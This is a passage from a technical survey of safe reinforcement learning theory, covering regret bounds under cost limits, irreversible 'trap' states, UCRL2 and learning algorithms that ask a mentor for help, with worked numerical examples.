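For an untried drug with $w = 1$, this is 0.95. The table gives the bounds in the usual symbols and their values for the running example, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Leading term × slack | Other term | Episodes until the bound is below $HK$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}$ | $H^5S^3A/\text{slack}^2$ | 6.7 billion |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^5S^3A/\text{slack}^2$ | 2.7 billion |
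| S-OPS | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^4S^3A/\text{slack}$ | 370 million |

DOPE+ has by far the smallest leading term, but its other term keeps the bound trivial for longer than that of S-OPS.

The known policy's slack, $d$, may be much smaller than the largest slack of any policy, $\rho$. Zuo and Stradi's own algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a slack of at least $\rho/2$, using the biased coin to stay within the limit, and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the safe one. Its regret is $\tilde O(\sqrt K/\rho + 1/(d\rho))$ if we show only the dependence on $K$ and the slacks. With $d = 0.05$ and $\rho = 5$ in the running example, its full bound becomes useful after about 2.6 billion episodes, compared with 27 billion for S-OPS.

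Zuo and Stradi also proved that no algorithm that satisfies the limit in every episode with high probability can improve on this dependence, except by logarithmic factors. Suppose an attractive action has an expected cost either exactly at the limit or about $1/\sqrt K$ above it. The learner can't reliably tell which from $K$ episodes. To be safe in both cases, it must give some probability to a safer action in every episode. The safest action's expected cost is only $\rho$ below the limit, so this probability must be about $1/(\rho\sqrt K)$, and the loss over $K$ episodes is of order $\sqrt K/\rho$.

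The term $1/(d\rho)$ comes from a problem with two attractive actions. One is $\rho$ below the limit and the other exceeds it by a larger multiple of $\rho$, but the learner does not know which one is safe. A policy that stays within the limit in both cases can try the two actions with a total probability of only about $d/\rho$. Each trial gives evidence of order $\rho^2$, so the average evidence per episode is of order $d\rho$, and the learner needs on the order of $1/(d\rho)$ episodes to identify the safe action. For $d = 0.01$ and $\rho = 0.1$, that is 1,000 episodes.

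A learner needs far fewer episodes if it may break the limit during training and only has to produce a good policy at the end. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, proved that $\tilde O(SAH^3/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes are enough to find a policy whose reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. This is the same rate as without a limit. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, their algorithm needs $\tilde O(SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\rho^2))$ episodes. In the running example, with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, these bounds are 320,000 and 512 million episodes.

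They also explain that UCBVI's proof does not carry over because it relies on the best policy also being the best from every later state, which may not be true under a cost limit. Their algorithm instead combines the infrequent updates used in modified MVP with a weight on costs that can take only a finite list of values.

### Safe on average

"Zero violation" in these theorems means that the expected cost of each episode is within the limit. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) states this convention for bandits, where the expectation is over both the learner's random choice of action and the action's random cost. In the drug example, the best safe policy makes about 50 of every 1,000 patients worse. Each of those patients is an episode with a cost of 1, twenty times the limit, but the total violation is zero.

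Under this convention, identical outcomes can also count differently. A doctor who alternates between the two drugs exceeds the limit with every second patient, while one who tosses a coin for each patient never exceeds it. On average, both give the strong drug to half of their patients and harm the same number. S-OPS and MA-OPS rely on the convention, because it counts an episode as safe even if the policy drawn at random is over the limit.

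One could limit bad episodes by lowering $\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.001, then by Markov's inequality, a policy that meets the limit has a probability of at most 0.001 of incurring a cost of 1 or more in an episode. But because costs cannot be negative, the slack is then at most 0.001, and the bound for OptPess-LP in the running example stays trivial for about $1.7\times10^{15}$ episodes.

Like any high-probability bound, the guarantee can fail in a fraction $\delta$ of runs. It also assumes that costs come from a fixed distribution. Genalti and colleagues cite a 2009 result that if an adversary chooses both rewards and costs, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of plays.

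### A limit at every step

Preventing collisions or overheating requires a limit on the cost of each action instead of on the total for an episode. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as safe if its own expected cost is at most $\tau$ and every state it can lead to has a safe action. For example, turning into a narrow street is unsafe if every way out is dangerous, even if the turn itself is harmless. The paper's algorithm, SVAE, is not given a safe policy. It treats every action as possibly safe until the data rule it out, so it breaks the limit while learning. The total excess over the limit, with no credit for steps below it, is at most $\tilde O(H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2)$. In the running example, this bound falls below $HK$ after about 8,600 episodes.

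A step-wise limit can even make the rewards easier to learn. If the unsafe actions are the ones with random effects, the total reward varies little among safe policies, so the part of SVAE's regret that comes from this variation is small. The regret bound has a separate term for the difficulty of recognising unsafe actions, and a lower bound shows that both difficulties are unavoidable.

To satisfy a limit at every step from the start, the learner needs a known safe action in every state. Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, make this assumption for linear MDPs, with safe actions that have zero cost. They prove zero violation with high probability and regret of

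$$\tilde O\Big(\big(1+\tfrac1\tau\big)\sqrt{\ln(1/\tau)\,d^3H^4K}\Big),$$

where $d$ is now the number of features. For $\tau = 0.1$, this is about 17 times the bound for LSVI-UCB without a limit. With 10 features and 20 steps, it becomes useful after about 110 million episodes instead of 400,000.

Roknilamouki and colleagues also found an error in a 2021 proof of this kind. The proof reused LSVI-UCB's confidence bound for all possible value functions, but that bound assumes a fixed set of actions. With a safety limit, a tiny change in the estimated costs can add or remove an action and make the value jump. They repaired the proof for problems in which the learner can move gradually from the safe action towards any other. A car at a junction cannot always do this, because it may be safe to wait or to accelerate hard but not to do anything in between. For some problems of this type, they add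 an initial phase in which the learner tries only small variations on the safe action.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also guarantees zero violation for step-wise limits, in problems with several competing rewards. Its limit is weaker because it applies to the cost at each step, averaged over all the states the policy might be in. A policy can therefore satisfy it while taking a dangerous action in a rarely visited state.

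Some bounds leave out part of the learning. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) covers problems with an unlimited number of states in which the learner must also discover the features. Its bounds on regret and violation both grow like $K^{3/4}$, divided by the slack. But for each counted episode, the learner runs $2H$ more to learn the features, and the bounds exclude the rewards and violations in those episodes. With 20 steps per episode, the bounds cover one episode in 41.

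### A race car with a cautious driver in reserve

None of the tabular algorithms could control a robot, because its positions and speeds vary continuously. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that also uses a known safe policy but replaces the tables with neural networks. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost of taking the proposed action and then following the safe policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the safe policy takes over. The learner trains on simulated episodes that end when this happens, so training favors behavior that avoids takeovers.

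Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The safe policy came from a simulator, and training continued on the real car. In results averaged over five repetitions, the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the safe policy, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

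SOOPER also has a theorem, which guarantees zero violation and regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the safe policy is safe on the real system and the learned model gives valid confidence intervals. The experiments used the disagreement among several neural networks instead of those intervals. The limit is again on expected cost, and five repetitions give little information about rare crashes. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems for future work: limits that hold with high probability in particular states, and learning without resets between episodes.

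## Mistakes that cannot be undone

The guarantees so far all depend on the learner's ability to recover from a mistake. In a bandit, a bad choice does not affect later rewards, and in the setting of UCBVI and OptPess-LP, each episode starts afresh. The guarantees therefore do not cover mistakes that rule out a restart, such as a car crash or a fatal medical error.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it permanently destroys long-term reward. Algorithms that keep exploring at random, such as Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, eventually enter every trap they encounter. Their regret can still be low if the process restarts, because a trap then reduces reward only in the episode in which they enter it.

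### UCRL2 and the way back

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, studied a process that never restarts. In place of the reset, they assume that the learner can always get back to where it was. The diameter of an MDP is the longest expected time needed to get from one state to another by the best route:

$$D = \max_{s\neq s'}\ \min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of steps } \pi \text{ takes from } s \text{ to } s'\big].$$

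When $D$ is finite, the best long-run average reward $\rho^*$ is the same from every starting state, and regret after $T$ steps is $T\rho^*$ minus the total reward the learner received. Their algorithm, UCRL2, works in phases. In each phase it does the following:

1. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities from all the data so far.
2. It forms the set of all MDPs consistent with the estimates. For an action with $N$ earlier visits at step $t$, the transition probabilities may differ from the estimates by a total of up to $\sqrt{14S\ln(2At/\delta)/N}$.
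3. It finds the policy and the MDP in this set that together give the highest average reward.
4. It follows that policy until it has taken some action in some state as often in this phase as in all the earlier ones together.

The third step is a form of value iteration that also chooses the transition probabilities, moving as much probability as the set allows to the most valuable next state. The learner rarely has to plan because of the doubling rule in the fourth step. With 10 states and 10 actions, a million steps contain at most about 1,630 phases.

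With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most

$$34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}.$$

The proof uses the diameter $D$ to limit how much one step can matter. In the optimistic MDP, no state can be worth over $D$ more than another, because the learner can go from the worse state to the better one in at most $D$ steps on average, giving up at most $D$ in reward. An error in the transition probabilities therefore adds at most about $D$ times its size to the regret. The errors are of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, and the terms $1/\sqrt N$ add up to order $\sqrt{SAT}$, so the total is of order $D\sqrt S\cdot\sqrt{SAT} = DS\sqrt{AT}$.

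Jaksch and colleagues also proved that if $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D\ge 20\log_A S$ and $T\ge DSA$, every algorithm has expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ on some MDP. With 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta=0.05$, the upper bound falls below $T$ after about 12 billion steps. The lower bound at that point is about 73,000.

Later algorithms reduced the factors of $S$ and $D$. Several replace the diameter with the bias span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between two starting states. The span never exceeds $D$ and can be far smaller if the slow routes between states are nearly as rewarding as the best policy. The table follows the comparison in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024), with $b$ as the span.

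| Algorithm | Regret, without logarithms | Must know a bound on $b$ | Practical to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | no | yes |
| UCRL2B | $S\sqrt{DAT}$ | no | yes |
| SCAL | $bS\sqrt{AT}$ | yes | yes |
| EBF | $\sqrt{bSAT}$ | yes | no |
| PMEVI-DT | $\sqrt{bSAT}$ | no | yes |

Zhang and Ji (2019) introduced EBF in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* and were the first to match the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Boone and Zhang's algorithm, PMEVI-DT, runs in polynomial time. Its full bound has a second term of order $bS^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}$, which grows almost as fast as the first. In the example, with a span of 20 and ignoring constants and logarithms, PMEVI-DT's bound falls below UCRL2's only after about $4\times10^{50}$ steps.

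### When there is no way back

UCRL2's bound gets weaker as recovery gets slower. If a breakdown takes 1,000 steps to repair instead of 20, the bound in the example stays trivial for about 40 trillion steps. If repair is impossible, no policy leads from the broken state to any other, so the expected travel time is infinite. That makes $D$ infinite, and the bound gives no guarantee at any $T$.

The diameter is also infinite when some state cannot be reached, so an infinite diameter does not always mean danger. UCRL2 can fail even then, because it may keep acting as if the unreachable state were reachable and very rewarding. In an experiment on such a problem, *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the older UCRL method had linear regret, while SCAL, which was given a bound on the span, quickly found the best policy. *Near Optimal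 Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives an algorithm that does not need this bound. It also proves that no algorithm can have logarithmic regret on such problems without first having linear regret for exponentially many steps.

Irreversible transitions can be harmless too. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that UCRL2's regret scales with a quantity smaller than the diameter $D$. This quantity measures the reward lost while moving between states, rather than the number of steps. It can be finite when $D$ is infinite, but only if the best policy earns the maximum reward on average. A low-reward trap that the learner cannot leave makes both quantities infinite.

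### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The learner faces two unlabelled actions. One leads to a state with high reward and the other to a state with low reward, and the learner can never leave either state.

Let the rewards be 1 and 0, starting from the second step. In the first world, action 1 leads to Heaven and action 2 to Hell. In the second world they are swapped. The learner has no data when it makes its first choice, so it picks action 1 with the same probability $p$ in both worlds. Its expected regret over $T$ steps is

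$$(1-p)(T-1)\ \text{ in the first world and }\ p\,(T-1)\ \text{ in the second.}$$

These add up to $T-1$, so the regret in at least one of the worlds is at least $(T-1)/2$. Over a million steps, that is nearly 500,000.

The proofs of the lower bounds for bandits also compare two worlds, but there the learner can tell them apart by playing the uncertain arm a few more times. Here the learner can tell them apart with certainty after a single trial, but after that trial it can no longer use what it learned.

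Waiting does not help, even if a third action lets the learner stay where it is for a reward of 1/2 per step. The learner sees the same thing in both worlds while it waits, so the probability of leaving at a given time by a given door is also the same in both. After leaving, it earns 1 per step in one world and 0 in the other, an average of 1/2. Its regret averaged over the two worlds is therefore about $T/2$ whatever it does. A known safe policy was enough for OptPess-LP because an unlucky trial there affected only one episode, whereas here the learner cannot undo its choice of door.

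Some papers avoid the problem by changing the definition of regret, comparing the learner with the best policy only in the states the learner visits. A learner in Hell then has zero regret from the second step onwards, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues reject this definition for high-stakes uses. The learner therefore needs some source of information besides its own trials. In most of the theory, this source is a mentor, a supervisor who shows what they would do when asked.

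### Survival as a product

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first studied learning with survival as the only goal. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving the whole run is the product of the payoffs, and regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's.

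When mistakes cannot be undone, the total regret has to tend to zero as the planned length of the run grows. An average loss that tends to zero is not enough. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner runs a risk of $1/\sqrt T$ in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, the average loss per round is 0.01, but the chance of surviving is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2\times10^{-44}$. For a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, the risk per round must be about one in a million.

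The learner never observes payoffs, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. All its information comes from the mentor. To apply that information to new inputs, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, and $\mu_t(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$, then

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\|x-x'\|$$

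for some constant $L$. Taking the advice that the mentor gave for a similar input adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. Advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for example, should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot in the same place.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, worst-case regret tends to 1, its largest possible value, which means that the mentor always survives but the learner almost never does. In the proof, inputs are random numbers from the interval between 0 and 1, which is divided into many equal sections. One of two actions is perfectly safe throughout each section, but which one varies independently from section to section. The other action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where the risk is $L$ times half the section's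 width.

With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and $L=1$, a learner that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 90% of the sections without one, and it can only guess in those. It is wrong in about 45% of rounds, and each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The expected number of catastrophes is 11.25, so the chance of survival is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000. The number of sections has to be chosen with care, because with a million sections the wrong actions would be so nearly safe that even a learner that was always wrong would survive with probability at least $e^{-1/2}$, or 61%.

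### How asking can be enough

In this example, the number of times the mentor's policy switches between actions grows without limit as $T$ grows. For their positive result, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited richness. With two actions, one measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign every possible pattern of actions. The class of policies that change from "wait" to "act" at a single threshold has a VC dimension of 1, because no policy in it acts on the lower of two inputs and waits on the higher.

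The inputs must also be spread out, so that no region is more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can pick each input exactly, the policy class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition that the class of threshold policies does not meet.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In each round, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds that policy's action for the current input. If the mentor has already chosen the same action for an input within a distance $r$ of the current one, the algorithm takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks occasionally at random, and lowers the weights of policies whose actions differ from the mentor's.

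The weights limit how often the learner's action differs from the mentor's, and the distance check limits the extra risk to $Lr$ each time. If $d$ numbers describe an input, then up to constants and logarithms the actions differ about $T^{1/(2d+1)}$ times, and $r$ is $T^{-2/(2d+1)}$. Total regret is therefore of order $T^{-1/(2d+1)}$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows. The learner asks on the order of $T^{(4d+1)/(4d+2)}$ questions. With $d=1$, $L=1$ and a million rounds, the learner asks about 100,000 questions and its action differs from the mentor's about 100 times. Each difference adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 1%.

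### Reward without resets

Avoiding catastrophe is easier than earning reward, since a robot that never moves may be perfectly safe. The 2025 paper extends the method to MDPs that never restart and may have states that are impossible to leave. Regret is the reward the mentor would have earned in $T$ steps minus the reward the learner earns, with each following its own path from the same starting state. If the mentor would have gone to Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the regret is $T-1$. The learner has no earlier advice about anything similar, so it asks the mentor at the first step and avoids that mistake.

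Local generalisation now applies to the transitions, so when two states are similar, the mentor's action for one must lead to nearly the same next-state probabilities as the mentor's action for the other. The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first starts with a learner that predicts the mentor's action, always sees the right answer afterwards, and makes at most, say, 10 mistakes. If it sees the answer on only 1% of steps, chosen at random, it learns from about one mistake in a hundred, so it makes at most about 1,000 on average. In general, asking $k$ times in $T$ steps multiplies the bound by $T/k$.

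The second reduction adds the distance check, which turns a bound on the number of mistakes into a bound on the total risk. With $k=T^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$ and $r=T^{-1/(d+1)}$, as in the 2025 paper, there are about $T^{1/(2d+2)}$ mistakes and the total risk is of order $T^{-1/(2d+2)}$.

The third reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged and splits its regret into two parts. The first is the reward lost by taking different actions from the mentor in the states the learner visits, which is at most the number of mistakes. The second is the reward lost by ending up in different states. Each mistake changes the next-state probabilities by at most $Lr$, and a learner that has reached different states from the mentor can lose at most $T$. The second part is therefore at most $T$ times the total risk, or order $T\cdot T^{-1/(2d+2)}$. The risk bound applies here because the learner never sees payoffs,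 so its behaviour doesn't depend on them. A single run therefore satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumption, including one defined as the chance of avoiding any given set of states.

If $v$ is the VC dimension of the class of policies, the final bounds are

$$\text{regret} = O\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2d+1}{2d+2}}\big(v\ln T+\tfrac1\sigma\big)\Big), \qquad \text{questions} = O\Big(T^{\frac{2d+1}{2d+2}}\big(v+\tfrac1\sigma+\mathbb{E}[w^d]\big)\Big),$$

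where $w$ is the largest distance between any two states that the learner visits. Both grow more slowly than $T$. Over a long enough run, the learner does nearly as well as the mentor per step and asks on a vanishing share of steps, although some mistakes are permanent. The mentor does not have to be optimal.

### The cost of dimension

The exponent approaches 1 quickly as $d$ grows. With all constants set to 1 and logarithms ignored, the average regret per step is $T^{-1/(2d+2)}$, and so is the share of steps on which the learner asks:

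| Numbers describing a state | Average regret after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | $10^4$ |
| 3 | 0.18 | $10^8$ |
| 10 | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 0.93 | $10^{202}$ |

With ten numbers per state, the learner may lose half of the available reward over a million steps and ask the mentor for help on half of those steps. The factor $w^d$ makes the bound even larger. Even for a cube with sides of length 1, the diagonal in ten dimensions is about 3.2, so $w^d$ is about 100,000. In the more detailed version of the theorem, this factor alone keeps the bound on questions above $T$ until $T$ reaches about $10^{55}$.

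The cause is the number of questions needed to ensure that every state is within distance $r$ of one where advice was already given. Halving $r$ in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for problems with infinitely many states in which every error is recoverable, so the exponent itself is not due to traps. The exponents in the 2024 paper are different, but not much better. With $d=10$ and a million rounds, they give a total extra risk of 0.52 and questions in 72% of rounds.

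The 2025 paper describes its algorithm as not ready for practical use. The algorithm must measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. Storing the weights also takes a lot of computation. The paper suggests giving the learner recorded examples at the start, so that it would not have to cover the whole space by asking.

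### Other uses of a mentor

Kosoy's learner can do better than its adviser. The adviser must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must take a long-term optimal action with at least some small probability. The learner starts with a finite list of $N$ hypotheses about the environment and the adviser. It picks one by posterior sampling and follows the best policy for it. But it takes an action itself only if, under every hypothesis it has not discarded, the adviser might take that action too. Otherwise it lets the adviser choose.

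Rewards in this model count for less the later they come. If the learner looks about a million steps ahead, then ignoring other factors, the bounds are about 3% of the maximum for regret and about 32 for the number of delegations. But both bounds also include a factor of $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, so with 100 hypotheses the regret bound is trivial unless the learner looks at least $10^{12}$ steps ahead. Delegating every choice would not guarantee low regret, because in a bandit, where nothing is a trap, an adviser who picks arms at random meets Kosoy's conditions.

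*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) lets the learner request sample runs from its current state. The paper's regret bound, like Kosoy's, is for a finite number of states. It also depends on how bad an irreversible action can be. According to Plaut, Zhu and Russell, both the regret and the number of sample runs are linear in $T$ in the worst case.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume much less about the environment, which may depend on its whole history and never repeat a state. Their learner has a countable list of possible worlds. It takes the most probable ones until their total probability reaches $\beta$, such as 95%, and follows the policy whose expected reward is highest in the worst of these worlds. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than this worst-case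 reward.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event $E$ that is not too complex to recognise, the learner's list contains a world that is identical to the real one until $E$ happens and gives zero reward for ever after. No data can count against this world while $E$ has not happened, so its probability stays at a fixed multiple $c$ of the real world's. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, it is always among the worlds that the learner considers, and causing $E$ looks worthless. With probability at least

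$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w},$$

where $w$ is the initial probability of the real world, the learner never causes $E$ for the first time. Only the mentor may. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. With $w=0.001$ and $c=0.01$, a 99% guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be one in ten million. The argument applies equally to welcome events, so a learner this pessimistic would also avoid a beneficial action with no precedent.

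Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. They give no rates, so the learner could still be asking at nearly every step after a billion steps. Their performance result compares the two policies from the learner's current situation, so a learner already in a trap could satisfy it. Ruling out traps therefore depends on the safety theorem. The method requires far too much computation except for very simple lists of worlds.

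### How much the mentor assumes

Assuming that a competent mentor is always available means assuming much of the safety one would like to prove. Plaut and colleagues' bounds compare the learner with the mentor, so if the mentor causes a catastrophe in 30% of runs, the bounds allow the learner to do so too. The mentor must also answer before the learner acts. The SOOPER race car makes 60 decisions a second, so a million steps take less than five hours. If ten numbers describe each state, the mentor would have to answer about 32 questions a second over that time.

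Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that anyone who uses AI where the stakes are high should make sure it has a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they write, "perhaps it is better to avoid the application altogether." They add that their bounds include rates, so even with a mentor who will eventually fail, one can calculate how quickly the learner becomes unsafe. The 2025 paper also argues that a mentor is a natural assumption where AI systems already work alongside people, such as backup drivers or doctors who supervise surgical robots.

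The first reply is reasonable for driving and surgery, which skilled people already do fairly safely. Heaven or Hell shows that the learner needs outside information, and the theorems show how a learner with a safe mentor can come to need the mentor only seldom. The mentor's job is also easier than in some forms of supervision, because a mentor who only demonstrates does not have to recognise dangerous plans. Cohen and Hutter note that a person who can be trusted to avoid disasters may still fail to recognise an unfamiliar sequence of actions that leads to one. But the replies do not address the number of questions the learner asks, where the bounds are weakest, and they do not help with tasks that no person can do safely.

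### Abstaining

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) drop the mentor, partly because it may be impractical to give every deployed AI system a human supervisor. Their learner already has a policy that works well on familiar inputs. For each new input, it either follows that policy or abstains. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero. Following the policy gives an expected reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. This expected reward differs between any two inputs by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

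If the inputs' average distance from the familiar input is infinite, then for some reward function, any algorithm that always acts on the first input has infinite expected regret. Learners that explore by simply trying things out are exposed to this problem, including UCB1, which begins by playing every arm once.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only inside a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops acting wherever the data show that acting does harm. The region is larger for longer runs, which can absorb larger losses. They prove that if inputs are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, regret grows more slowly than $T$, although the bound again depends exponentially on the dimension. The learner's outside information is that acting is good at the familiar input and that the reward can change only so fast.

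That information is of little use far from the familiar input. Suppose $L=1$ and every input in a run of 1,000 steps is at a distance of 1,000. The reward for acting on them might be 1 or −999. If it is −999, a single attempt loses 999, but if it is 1, a learner that never acts misses out on 1,000 over the run. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when every input is this far away. Their model also requires abstaining to be safe at every step, which would not be true for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.
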